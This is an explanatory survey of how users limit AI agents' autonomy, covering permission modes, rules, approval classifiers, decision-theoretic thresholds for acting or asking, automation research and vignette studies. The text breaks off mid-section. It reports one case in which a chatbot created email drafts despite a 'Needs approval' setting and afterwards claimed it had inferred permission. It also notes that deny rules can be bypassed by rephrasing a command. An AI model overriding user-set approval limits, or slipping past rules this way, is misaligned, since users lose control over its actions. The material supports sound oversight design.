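# User control over how far an AI agent may act autonomously

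## What it means to set limits on an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions through software tools to reach a goal a user has given it. A chatbot can draft a reply to an email, while an agent with access to the mailbox can also open the message, send the reply and file the thread. Other actions include running a command on a computer and paying for a train ticket. Some actions are harder to reverse than others, so a person who gives an agent a task also has to decide how much of it the agent may do alone.

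A limit is anything the user sets to specify what the agent may do alone, what it must ask about first and what it must not do. It can be a sentence in the request, a rule in a settings file, a mode chosen from a menu or an answer to a question that comes up during the task. These differ a good deal in how firmly they bind the agent and how long they last, but the differences are easy to miss because they all look like instructions.

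### Autonomy, capability and the user's role

Autonomy is how much the agent does without the user's involvement. It can vary independently of capability, which is how much the agent is able to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every step, and a weak agent can have a lot of autonomy on a narrow, simple task. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that has only a calculator and runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy.

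A limit can restrict what an agent is able to do or what it may do without asking. A person who worries about losing mail can remove the agent's delete function, or keep it and make the agent ask before each deletion. Removing the function requires no further attention, but the person must then do every deletion by hand. If the agent asks first, it can still delete mail, but the person has to answer each request.

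Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the user's role. Their own example is a research report on the economic effects of generative AI, but cleaning up a mailbox also illustrates the levels. An *operator* does the sorting and asks the agent for help, such as suggesting a search that would find old newsletters. A *collaborator* splits the work with the agent, perhaps keeping the personal letters and handing over the rest, and can take over the agent's share at any time. A *consultant* gives preferences and feedback when the agent asks, but leaves the planning and the clean-up to the agent and no longer takes over the work. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency stop.

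The roles give a quick answer to who is in charge, but they fit real settings loosely. Feng and colleagues wrote them for developers deciding how to build an agent, and each role describes the agent as a whole, whereas a person's limits tend to vary by action. The same user may be an observer while the agent searches the mailbox and an approver before it sends anything. That user may also have forbidden deletion, which is a restriction on the agent's tools and so falls outside the five levels. The approver role also depends on the agent recognising which actions are consequential enough to raise, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem.

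### One request under six kinds of control

Suppose someone connects an agent to an email account and types "clean up my inbox". The request leaves open whether the agent should archive messages or delete them, whether it should unsubscribe from mailing lists (which sends something to a stranger in the user's name), and whether a two-year-old message from a landlord is clutter.

The simplest way to limit an agent is a written instruction, such as "archive the old newsletters, but leave anything from my family alone." Users can decide this in advance, in their own words, and make distinctions that no settings menu offers. But the model has to interpret "old" and "family" and then follow the instruction. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code, its agent mainly for software projects, that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what the program around it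 allows. One Claude Code setting gives instructions more force by having a second model check proposed actions against boundaries the user has stated in the conversation. However, Anthropic warns that because this model rereads the conversation at each check, a boundary can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation and drops the message that stated it. Anthropic advises users who need a hard guarantee to set a rule that the program enforces.

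Rules sort actions into allow, ask and deny. For a mailbox, the user might allow reading and labelling, require the agent to ask before sending, and deny deletion. The program checks these rules however the model interprets the request, but they cannot capture the user's reasons for them. In Claude Code, deny takes precedence over ask, and ask over allow, however specific the competing rule is. If a mail agent followed the same order, a user who had denied all deletion could not add an exception for one shop's advertisements. Rules also match the form of an action rather than its effect. Anthropic gives the example of a deny rule against `git push`, the command that uploads code to a shared repository. The rule stops commands that begin with those words but misses the same upload when the agent phrases the command slightly differently. Similarly, a mailbox rule that denies "delete" might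 not stop the agent from using "move to trash".

A permission mode replaces this list with a single choice covering whole kinds of action, usually for a session. ChatGPT's settings for connected apps work similarly, but persist until the user changes them. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels: always ask, read without asking, take low-risk actions without asking, and allow everything. At the second level, the agent could read ten years of correspondence without asking, but would ask before changing anything. At the third, the user lets OpenAI decide which actions are low-risk. The company's examples of actions that may need further review include sending an email and creating, editing or deleting a record. They don't include archiving four hundred newsletters, so a user could reasonably expect the agent either to ask first or to go ahead.

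With plan approval, the user reviews a proposed series of steps before the agent starts on them. One version of the side panel in Claude's browser extension works this way. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the plan names the websites Claude will use and the approach it will follow. After approval, Claude works within those bounds and checks again before certain sensitive steps, such as downloading a file. If the user asks Claude to clean up an inbox, the plan shows how Claude interprets "clean up" while that is still easy to correct. However, Claude writes the plan before reading the mail, so it can propose archiving newsletters but cannot list the awkward cases it will find later. Users cannot authorize the extension to permanently delete emails, because Anthropic prohibits this in every mode.

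A permission prompt comes last and is the most concrete. The user approves or refuses a specific action, such as archiving these messages. The user has the best information at this point but decides on only one action, so most prompts also offer a standing permission that covers later actions. This permission can be much broader than the original request. In the Chrome extension, a prompt about one action on a mail site includes an option to always allow actions on that site, which covers nearly everything the agent might do there. On ChatGPT's approval card, one button approves both the current action and all future low-risk actions on that account.

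An approval classifier replaces the prompts with a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place, judging each against the request and a set of safety rules. OpenAI's reason for using a separate model is that the agent doing the task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The user makes only one decision, to delegate, before the agent has done anything. If the request is "clean up my inbox", the classifier then has to decide from those four words whether the user authorised deletion.

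### How a limit becomes something the software enforces

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) divides the process between the user's choice and the agent's behaviour into three layers. *Specification* is how the user states a policy, which may be in ordinary language, from a fixed list of options, with security labels such as "public" and "private", as structured rules, or as a program. *Derivation* is how the system turns that statement into internal rules. It may use the user's choice as given, translate it by a fixed procedure, have a model translate it, or skip the statement and have a model predict what the user would want from the request and its context. *Enforcement* is how the system detects a violation while the agent is running. Ordinary code can check each action, a model can judge it, or the system can ask the user. In the weakest arrangement, nothing checks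 the agent's actions, and the agent just tries to comply.

When a user tells an email agent to leave family mail alone, something has to turn "family" into a list of addresses. If the list omits a sister's work account, the agent will archive the emails she sends from it, even if the limit is enforced perfectly. If the list is right but enforcement relies only on the agent to comply, the agent may still archive them. In both cases, the user sees only that the emails are missing and cannot tell whether the list or the enforcement failed.

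Michael and Roesner applied this scheme to 21 research proposals from 2024 to mid-2026 that give individual users, and not only the product's maker, some say over the policy. Twelve try to spare the user effort. Six of these accept policies in ordinary language, five predict the policy from context without asking for one, and one extrapolates from a few past decisions. Eleven express policies in a formal notation, which removes ambiguity. Twelve enforce policies deterministically, so that the same action under the same policy always gets the same result. Michael and Roesner conclude that no proposal achieves all three aims, although their own lists include one system, FORGE, in all three groups. Even so, policies that are easy for a person to write are generally hard for a machine to enforce exactly.

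A less technical gap may matter more to users. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let people change or revoke a permission after setting it, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. Two others learn from the user's answers as they go and offer no way to prevent or undo this learning. The assumption seems to be that people know what they want at the start and won't change their minds.

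Commercial products do better on revision and worse on almost everything else in the comparison. In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tried five of them: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (a desktop agent), ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They gave the chatbots a test Gmail account, asked them to draft and send an email under each available setting, then revoked access and tried again. The products tended either to ask the user constantly or to leave the decision to an automatic process that the user could barely see or adjust. ChatGPT's chat mode, for example, asked about every action under a permission policy and offered no way to approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which drives a remote browser, offered no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.

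The Claude chatbot let users mark each tool as "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", but it did not always follow the approval setting. With email drafts on "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created one without asking, and the browser's log showed the request tagged as requiring no approval. When asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from the prompt. Michael and Roesner reproduced this on at least three occasions and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unsent draft does little harm, but users had no setting that reliably made Claude ask every time, even though "Needs approval" appeared to do so. In Claude Cowork, once users had granted permission to delete files in a folder, they could not withdraw it within the app. A new session started without that permission, but an old one kept it whenever the user reopened it.

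This was a hands-on trial of five products from two companies, without access to the code, so it shows what these settings did on certain days but not how often they did it. Michael and Roesner also cite a separate survey of 18 web agents by Zhang and Wang, which similarly found that the authorisations that take effect are broader than the ones users select.

### The settings in late 2026

Defaults have changed since those tests. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that sessions on most of its individual and team plans would start with a classifier reviewing actions in place of the user. An October update extended this to new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans. In current versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start with the classifier on every plan, unless the user or their organisation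 has chosen another setting. Terminal users see a one-time notice about this.

Claude Code has six modes, laid out in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands in the working folder | Claude Code asks the user |
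| Plan | Reading, plus exploratory commands the classifier approves | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Everything the classifier does not block | Blocked; after repeated blocks, Claude Code asks the user |
| Don't ask | Reading and whatever the user approved beforehand | Refused without a question |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Deny rules still block, and a few cases such as deleting the home folder still prompt |

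The modes' names are not a reliable guide to what they allow. "Don't ask" sounds permissive but tightly restricts the agent, because it is meant for automated runs where nobody is there to answer. "Accept edits" also lets the agent delete files in the working folder. In a typical session, the first option on the plan approval screen both accepts the plan and switches the session to auto mode, so a user who chooses it to approve one set of steps also sets how much supervision everything afterwards will get.

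Auto mode is less opaque than the automatic review Michael and Roesner encountered in the chatbot. Anthropic publishes a long list of what the classifier blocks by default, including mass deletion in cloud storage and sending sensitive data to outside addresses, and a user can print the full rules. Explicit ask rules still produce a prompt, and deny rules still block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. But the user cannot know in advance how a model will apply the rules to a particular action, and Anthropic advises against using the mode to replace review of sensitive operations.

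OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, currently recommends "Ask for approval" for most local tasks. In that mode, the agent may read and edit files in the current workspace and run routine commands, but it must ask before using the internet or leaving the workspace. Automatic review and full access appear in the desktop app's menu only after the user has switched them on in the settings. OpenAI also separates the sandbox, which limits the files and network resources the agent can reach, from the approval setting, which determines who decides whether the agent may go beyond those limits. Letting a model handle approvals therefore doesn't change the sandbox's limits.

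Other vendors offer much the same options. xAI's coding agent cycles through normal, plan, auto and always-approve modes. In November 2026 Amazon's coding tool Kiro added a mode between Michael and Roesner's two extremes. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes a model that approves routine actions, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user when it is unsure. This directs the user's attention to the uncertain cases, provided the model can detect its own uncertainty.

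A user in late 2026 has plenty of ways to set a limit, but the existence of a setting is little evidence that it works. Much depends on whether the limit expresses what the person wants. "Allow low-risk actions" may grant more than tidying a mailbox needs (over-permissioning) or withhold something the job requires (under-permissioning), and the person may not know their own preference until a real case comes up. They may also misunderstand the setting they chose, as anyone who took "Needs approval" literally would. Over time, a limit typed at the start of a session can drop out of the conversation, a folder permission can outlast the task it was for, and a software update can change the mode in which the next session begins. The evidence therefore has to cover whether a limit expresses what the person wants, whether the person understands it, and whether it lasts.

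## The theory of when an agent should act, ask or hold back

Whether a setting such as "allow low-risk actions" suits someone depends on how often the agent guesses right and how bad a wrong guess would be. In the 1990s, researchers building assistants for email and calendars quantified both. Their reasoning helps explain when a permission prompt is worth having.

### Two thresholds for one assistant

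Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory described her "interface agents" to a broad computing audience in a 1994 article, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*. The agents sorted mail, scheduled meetings and filtered news, and they learned each user's habits partly by watching. According to Brandeis University's *Agents*, lecture notes on the article, Maes wanted to solve two problems. An agent has to know when and how to help, and its user has to trust it enough to hand work over.

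*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes an agent that learned to predict how a user would handle each message. Whenever the user handled a message, the agent stored the action along with features of the message, such as the sender and the keywords in the subject line. When a new message arrived, the agent looked up the most similar stored cases (five, for example) and used them to predict the user's action. It also calculated its confidence in the prediction, which rose when the cases supporting it were more numerous and more similar to the new message than the cases against it, and fell when the agent had few similar cases.

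The user set two thresholds for the agent's confidence. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action and left the choice to the user. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and kept a record the user could view later. Each kind of action had its own pair of thresholds, so a user could require more confidence before the agent did anything hard to reverse.

The agent's confidence level measured only how closely a situation resembled past cases, so a level of 0.8 did not mean that the agent was right eight times in ten. Maes and Kozierok therefore suggested plotting the agent's past predictions, right and wrong, against its confidence, so that users could set the do-it threshold above most of the mistakes. They tested seven scheduling agents with simulated users on several months' worth of meeting problems. The agents developed high confidence in most of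 their correct predictions and low confidence in almost all of the incorrect ones. Maes and Kozierok expected agents to learn more slowly from real people, because real people are inconsistent.

Maes and Kozierok also argued that an agent should start with little autonomy. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had objected that a sophisticated, autonomous agent would leave its user feeling out of control. Maes and Kozierok replied that if an agent develops its abilities gradually, the user has time to learn how it makes decisions. The user could also train the agent on made-up cases, for example by creating an empty message from a particular sender and dragging it into a folder. Maes never expected agents to stop making mistakes. In a 1995 remark collected by Elon University, she said that delegating to anyone, human or program, means giving up some accuracy.

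### Deriving the thresholds from costs

Maes and Kozierok left users to find good thresholds themselves, but Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) showed how to calculate them. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software may take the next step. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design at the University of Wisconsin, was still presenting the paper in spring 2026 as the foundational framework for software that acts unprompted.

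Horvitz's example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something, using a text classifier that Horvitz's team had first trained on about 1,000 messages. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

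To derive the rule, let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, given everything the agent can observe. Let *C* be the cost of acting when the user does not want it, and *B* the cost of holding back when the user does. If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it holds back, the expected cost is *pB*. Acting is better when (1 − *p*)*C* is less than *pB*, which rearranges to:

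*p* > *C*/(*C* + *B*)

Horvitz assigns a utility to each of the four combinations of acting or not acting and the user wanting the action or not. *C* is how much worse acting is than not acting when the user doesn't want the action, and *B* is how much better acting is when the user does. Only these two differences affect the threshold. If a mistaken action is as bad as a missed one, the agent should act whenever the user is more likely than not to want the action. If a mistaken action is nine times as bad, the agent needs to be 90% sure.

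Suppose that the agent can ask, that a question takes time and attention worth *a* to the user, and that the answer is always correct. The loss from asking is then *a* whether or not the user wants the action. Asking is the best choice when *a* is less than both (1 − *p*)*C*, the expected loss from acting, and *pB*, the expected loss from holding back. The agent should therefore hold back when *p* is below *a*/*B*, act when it is above 1 − *a*/*C*, and ask in between, which gives two thresholds much like Maes's. If *a* is so large that the first threshold exceeds the second, asking is never worthwhile and the simple rule applies again. Horvitz's own version is slightly more general because it allows the loss from asking to be larger when the user does not want the action.

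The harm done by an unwanted or missed action depends on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A missed action does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers the threshold. A mailbox setting chosen on a quiet Sunday may therefore need to change by Monday morning.

### Archiving and deleting

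In this example, leaving one unwanted message in the inbox does one unit of harm (*B* = 1), and answering a prompt is a fifth as annoying (*a* = 0.2). Archiving a newsletter by mistake does little harm because the user can still search for it, so *C* = 1. Permanently deleting a message by mistake is much worse, so *C* = 50. The values are invented, but the gap between the two cases does not depend on the exact numbers.

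| | Archive a newsletter (*C* = 1) | Permanently delete a message (*C* = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot ask | Act above 0.5 | Act above 0.98 |
| The user reads every prompt | Ask between 0.2 and 0.8, act above that | Ask between 0.2 and 0.996, act above that |
| The user approves half the prompts unread | Ask between 0.47 and 0.6, act above that | Ask between 0.97 and 0.992, act above that |

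The second row shows why one autonomy slider cannot suit both archiving and permanent deletion, if the slider sets how sure the agent must be before it acts. Suppose the agent is 95% sure about each of 400 newsletters. Archiving them all has an expected loss of 20, while asking about each one has a total loss of 80. With the slider at 0.996, the agent asks 400 times. If the user gets tired of this and lowers the slider to 0.8, the agent will archive the newsletters without asking, but it will also permanently delete any message it is 95% sure about. Each of those deletions has an expected loss of 2.5, more than twelve times the loss from asking.

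A single slider could work if it instead set *a*, how much the user minds an interruption. The software would then calculate a separate threshold for each action. But somebody would have to supply a value of *C* for every action, as OpenAI roughly does for ChatGPT's low-risk setting.

Reducing *C* is often easier than raising *p*. If the agent moves messages to a trash folder that keeps them for a month, the harm from a mistake might fall from 50 to 2, and the agent could act when *p* is 0.9. Horvitz similarly advises designers to let software do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

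One question can also settle many actions, as when the agent's only doubt about those 400 newsletters is what the user means by "old". Asking then beats both acting and holding back whenever *p* is between 0.0005 and 0.9995. This is the best theoretical argument for plan approval and for asking questions during setup. It holds only if the agent can identify what it is unsure about and the same doubt applies to every action.

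### When prompts become expensive or go unread

The calculation so far treats every prompt as equally burdensome, but the tenth interruption in an afternoon is probably worse than the first. Suppose each prompt raises *a* by 0.02 for every later one. After fifteen prompts, *a* has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, and the two newsletter thresholds meet at 0.5. From then on, the agent should archive or leave a newsletter without asking. For permanent deletion, asking is still worthwhile between 0.5 and 0.99, but the agent should leave alone many messages it would have asked about at the start.

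The agent should also ration its questions from the start. If twenty more prompts are likely to follow, the first one adds 0.4 to their combined burden on the user, which brings its own total burden to 0.6. A question about a newsletter can never save more than 0.5, so in this case it isn't worth asking. An agent that considers only the immediate burden will use up the user's patience on newsletters before it gets to the deletions.

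Unread prompts weaken the argument more. Let *r* be the probability that the user approves without reading. A prompt then has an expected loss of *a* + *r*(1 − *p*)*C*, because some unwanted actions still get through. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the user wants a message permanently deleted. If the user reads every prompt, the expected loss from asking is 0.2, and asking is clearly right. If the user approves half of them unread, the expected loss from asking is 2.7, compared with only 0.9 for leaving the message where it is. In that case, the agent should not ask until it is about 97% sure. Making the prompts effortless would lower that threshold only to about 96%.

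Once the user approves more than about 80% of deletion prompts unread, asking is never the best choice, whatever the agent's confidence. The agent should act if its confidence is above 0.98 and otherwise hold back, as if it had no way to ask. The same reasoning supports deny rules, because forbidding an action is safer than asking about it when a mistake would be extremely harmful and there is any real chance of careless approval. The theory shows how much the best choice depends on how quickly people stop reading prompts, but measuring that takes experiments.

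### Levels of automation and the functions they combine

Acting, asking and holding back are three points on a longer scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) distinguished ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, their study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. In the condensed wording that later researchers mostly use, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then reports what it did. At level 8 it reports only when asked, and at level 9 only when it decides to. At level 10 it decides and acts on its own, ignoring the person.

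A permission prompt is level 5 on the scale. Crossing Maes's do-it threshold moves an action to level 8, because the user learns what happened only by calling up the report. Level 6, which the cost rule leaves out, gives the user a period to veto the action and treats silence as consent. LookOut treated silence as refusal, so if the user ignored its question, it waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. A veto period saves an attentive user some clicks, but if the user has left the desk, the agent acts without approval, as it would at level 7.

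A single scale is too coarse because it ranks a whole system by one number. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Two mail agents might both seem to sit in the middle of the scale. One reads the entire mailbox and recommends what to delete, but leaves the deleting to the user. The other reads only the messages the user selects, then files them by a rule the user wrote. The first takes over most of the reading and judging, while the second mainly does the filing. A user concerned about privacy might accept only the second, but "medium autonomy" describes both. The five user roles in Feng and colleagues' scheme have the same weakness.

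The division also shows how little control a user may keep by approving actions. When an agent proposes to archive 400 newsletters, the user makes the final choice, but the agent has already decided which messages count as newsletters and how to summarise them. If a landlord's letter is among the 400, the approval prompt may not show it. Most permission settings are strictest about the fourth function and most relaxed about the first, because reading changes nothing. But errors in reading and sorting can mislead the user who approves the action.

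Neither scheme predicts very well how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human operators of automated systems, agree with Kaber's critique that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They attribute part of the problem to research in constrained, artificial settings. The levels and functions are still useful for stating exactly what someone has delegated, but they give less reason to expect that level 5 will keep a person in control.

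### Bainbridge's argument about supervision

Parasuraman and colleagues observed that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already argued that automation changes the work in a way that leaves people less able to supervise the machine. She wrote about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft.

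Bainbridge argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, and skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. The operator also needs a sense of what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get it, but in an emergency nobody has the time. Because something has already gone wrong when operators take over, they need more skill than usual, and years of monitoring have left them with less.

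Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator cannot check the computer's decisions one by one as they happen, because the company installed it to make them better and faster than the operator can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training the people who supervise them.

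Some of this applies poorly to a mailbox. Archiving a message is not a delicate physical skill, and a mail agent, unlike an aircraft, can usually stop and wait for its user. The loss of current knowledge applies much better. Someone who has let an agent handle the mail for three months no longer knows which correspondence is still active, and so is less able to judge a proposed deletion than on the first day. The checking problem also applies, perhaps more strongly. Bainbridge's operators had mostly run their plants by hand before the computers arrived, and she worried about the later generations who would not have. Many people who use a coding agent are already in that position, because they could not have written the code themselves.

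Her argument also points to a gap in the cost rule, which treats *r*, the chance that the user approves a request without reading it, as fixed. If she is right, *r* rises as the agent improves, because a user who has seen hundreds of sensible requests has little reason to read the next one. A better agent would make fewer mistakes, but the user would be less likely to catch each one.

Bainbridge's remedies all have drawbacks. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period each shift or practise on a simulator. If a person has to check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. She warned against keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because the operators would then stop trusting it.

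### The numbers the theory needs

Applying the cost rule requires an estimate of how bad each mistake would be for the particular user. LookOut came with default values and let users change them, either by rating the outcomes or by setting the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that setting a threshold implicitly rates the outcomes, but he reports no test of whether people could do either well. Choosing an accurate threshold may be hard. If a prompt is 0.2 times as bad as a leftover message, a threshold of 0.99 implies that a wrong deletion is 20 times as bad as a leftover message, and 0.996 implies 50 times. Few people could say which they meant, and the two positions would be almost indistinguishable on a slider.

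Actions of the same kind can also do different amounts of harm. "Delete" covers both an expired advertisement and the only copy of a signed lease, but a threshold for deletion treats them alike. Some harms fall on other people, as when an agent sends a confused reply to a client. Other harms have little to do with the result. A person may be almost certain to want a condolence letter sent and still want to make that decision themselves. The rule would let a confident agent send it, because the rule depends only on whether the user wants the action, not on whether the user has authorized it.

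The theory also assumes that *p* is known, although an agent's estimate of its own accuracy can be badly wrong. If an agent reports 99.7% confidence in its deletions but is right only 95% of the time, it will delete without asking, and the expected loss will be twelve times that of a prompt. A threshold of 0.996 allows one mistake in 250. To be 95% confident that an agent meets that standard, someone would have to check about 750 of its deletions and find no mistakes. A vendor can collect that many cases across its customers, but the result applies to the average mailbox and may change with the next model update.

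## Experiments that ask people about concrete situations

Few people could say how many times worse it is to delete an email wrongly than to leave an unwanted newsletter in the inbox, but most could say whether they would let an agent delete a particular email. A setting such as "may use health data" leaves the user to imagine the details. One person may picture a step count going to a fitness app, and another a diagnosis going to an employer. A concrete case specifies the data, the recipient and the consequence, so the answer has a clear meaning, although it covers only that case.

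Contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, gives a reason to expect these details to matter. It holds that sharing is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting in which it happens. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, list five features that define a setting: the type of data, the sender, the person the data is about, the recipient, and the "transmission principle", or the terms on which the data is shared. A blood test result may properly go from a patient to a hospital but not to the patient's manager. A switch labelled "health data" specifies only the type of data. The paper also distinguishes a community's shared norms from one person's preferences. A user who sets limits for an agent is expressing preferences, which may be stricter or looser than the norms.

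Researchers study these judgements with vignettes, which are short descriptions of hypothetical situations, and ask participants what they would decide in each one. By changing one detail at a time and assigning the versions at random, researchers can find out which details change the answers. The method also works for agents that nobody has built yet. However, participants' answers don't affect their own data, and participants see only a few situations, all of which the researchers chose.

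### Twenty requests from an imaginary assistant

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, used vignettes to study which data people would let an agent share. They recruited 205 people in the United States and removed two for invalid responses. Participants imagined that they were training a futuristic personal assistant. In five questions they picked the tools and data the assistant would need for a request. In 20 more, the assistant wanted to share data with a tool, and participants had four possible answers:

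- yes, always share
- yes, but ask me next time
- no, but ask me next time
- no, never share

The researchers had a language model write requests covering eight domains and 21 tools, then removed the redundant ones, which left 65 questions. In five of each participant's 20 permission questions, they added data that the task did not need. Every permission question came with a warning that the agent or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data. Participants had also answered questions about their privacy concerns at the start, which tends to make people more cautious.

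Despite the warnings, over-permissioning was common. Only 3.0% of participants never shared data that a task didn't need, and 8.9% never withheld data that it did need. Nobody got every item right. Wu and colleagues report that 90% of participants over-permissioned on at least 15.4% of requests, and that 18.7% gave appropriate permissions for at least 90% of data types. These two figures cannot have the same denominator, because then at most 10% of participants could have given appropriate permissions at least 90% of the time. The conclusion that over-permissioning was much more common than under-permissioning is safer than the exact rates.

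"Appropriate" here means that the answer matched the researchers' list of what each tool needs, so the study measures how well permissions fit the task rather than what the person wants. Participants withheld a child's name 65.1% of the time and passport information 54.0% of the time. These refusals count as under-permissioning where the tool needed the information, but they may be exactly the limits those people want. Half of the participants who withheld an account password had named finance as a domain that worried them. Participants over-shared the name of their online workspace in 88.9% of instances, but many of them may not have minded.

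Answers varied a good deal by domain:

| Domain | "Always share" | "Never share" |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% |
| All domains | 33.8% | 10.7% |

The remaining answers, more than half of the total, applied only to the current request, so even when people could see the data and the tool involved, they usually preferred to be asked again.

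A separate setting for each domain would still be too coarse. Within travel, participants chose "always share" for 43.9% of calendar requests but only 17.8% of cloud storage requests. Wu and colleagues explain that the cloud drive in their travel questions always held documents such as passport scans. The low figure therefore reflects how people feel about sharing such documents, and participants might have answered very differently about a folder of holiday photos.

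### What people do with data the task does not need

Fewer participants chose "always share" at least once on questions with planted unnecessary data mixed in (74.4%) than on questions with only necessary data (82.8%). Wu and colleagues suggest that people become more cautious about automatic sharing when they see the agent make mistakes.

That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Each participant answered 15 questions without unnecessary data and only five with it, so they had fewer chances to choose "always share" when unnecessary data was involved. Someone who picks that answer on one question in ten has a 79% chance of using it at least once in 15 questions and a 41% chance in five. The proportion could therefore fall even if nobody became more cautious. The figures for "never share" are more convincing, because the proportion of participants who chose it at least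 once rose from 68.0% to 78.8% even though they had a third as many chances.

Participants' beliefs about what a task required made a much bigger difference. They shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. Wu and colleagues take the 78% as a sign that many users believe the agent even when it is wrong. But their table classifies the data by what participants judged necessary, so some may have misjudged the task without being influenced by the agent.

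A concrete question does not guarantee an informed answer. Someone who thinks a domestic flight booking requires a passport number will approve a request for one, however clearly the prompt describes it. Explaining why the agent is requesting each item might help, provided the explanation is true. It would not help with the 38% where people shared data they knew the task didn't need.

### Consistent answers within one session

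A few scenarios can set a lasting limit only if people answer consistently, and Wu and colleagues found that they often did. About 85% of participants either allowed every item or refused every item in entertainment and smart home, compared with between 32% and 44% in shopping, finance and travel. The researchers used this consistency to build a model that predicts a user's permissions.

All the answers came from one session of about 18 minutes, so they don't show whether people would decide the same way a month later. The measure of consistency is also lenient. It covers only data the task needed, so a participant who said yes to everything counts as perfectly consistent, and it combines "always share" with "yes, but ask me next time", which are very different instructions to an agent. With 20 questions over eight domains, many participants would have seen only two or three per domain.

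Guo and colleagues found much less regularity. Their 169 US participants each judged about ten of 60 scenarios involving messages that reveal private information. For each scenario, they said yes or no to nine versions of the message, which combined three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. In one scenario, someone tells a mutual friend about the new routine of a woman who has survived intimate partner violence. The least revealing version says only that a friend is settling into a healthier routine, while the most revealing one names her and says where she jogs every morning and which support meeting she attended.

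A participant's answers in any two scenarios matched on an average of 64% of the nine versions, compared with the 50% expected if people answered yes or no at random with equal probability. No participant drew the line in the same place in every scenario. Different people judging the same scenario from the same role agreed on 59% of the versions, so a participant's answers in another scenario predicted their answers only slightly better than a stranger's answers in the same scenario did.

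The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they chose their scenarios differently. Most of the requests in Wu and colleagues' study were for data that a tool had a good reason to use. Guo and colleagues deliberately chose scenarios that break accepted privacy norms, since those are likely to reveal the limits of what people accept. People can be predictable about routine requests but not about difficult ones, so an agent that learned its user's limits from routine requests would seem reliable until it met a request where those limits mattered.

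### When the sender is an agent

Guo and colleagues also tested whether people set different limits on sharing information when an AI agent does it. They told half the participants that the sender was sharing the information personally, and the other half that the sender's AI agent would write and send the message automatically. Participants took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about.

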